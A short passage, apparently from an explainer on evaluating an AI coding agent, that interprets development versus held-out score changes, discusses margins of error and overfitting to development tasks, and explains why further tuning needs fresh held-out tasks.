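| 14 | −10 | 2 | The changes make the agent worse on new tasks |
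| 0 | 0 | 0 | These ten changes probably move the score by no more than 8 points, but other changes might do more |

In the third case, the team has only weak evidence that its development gain was mostly luck and fit to the development tasks, because the two gains differ by 11 points and the margin of error on that difference is also about 11 points. Adding held-out tasks would resolve this better than doing more runs on the same ones.

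None of these results would show which of the ten changes mattered. The team could remove them one at a time and rerun the development tasks, but with a margin of error of about 8 points, this would detect only large effects. A claim about coding in general would need held-out tasks of kinds the developers had never seen. If the developers read the failed held-out attempts and make an eleventh change, they will need 100 new tasks to test it.
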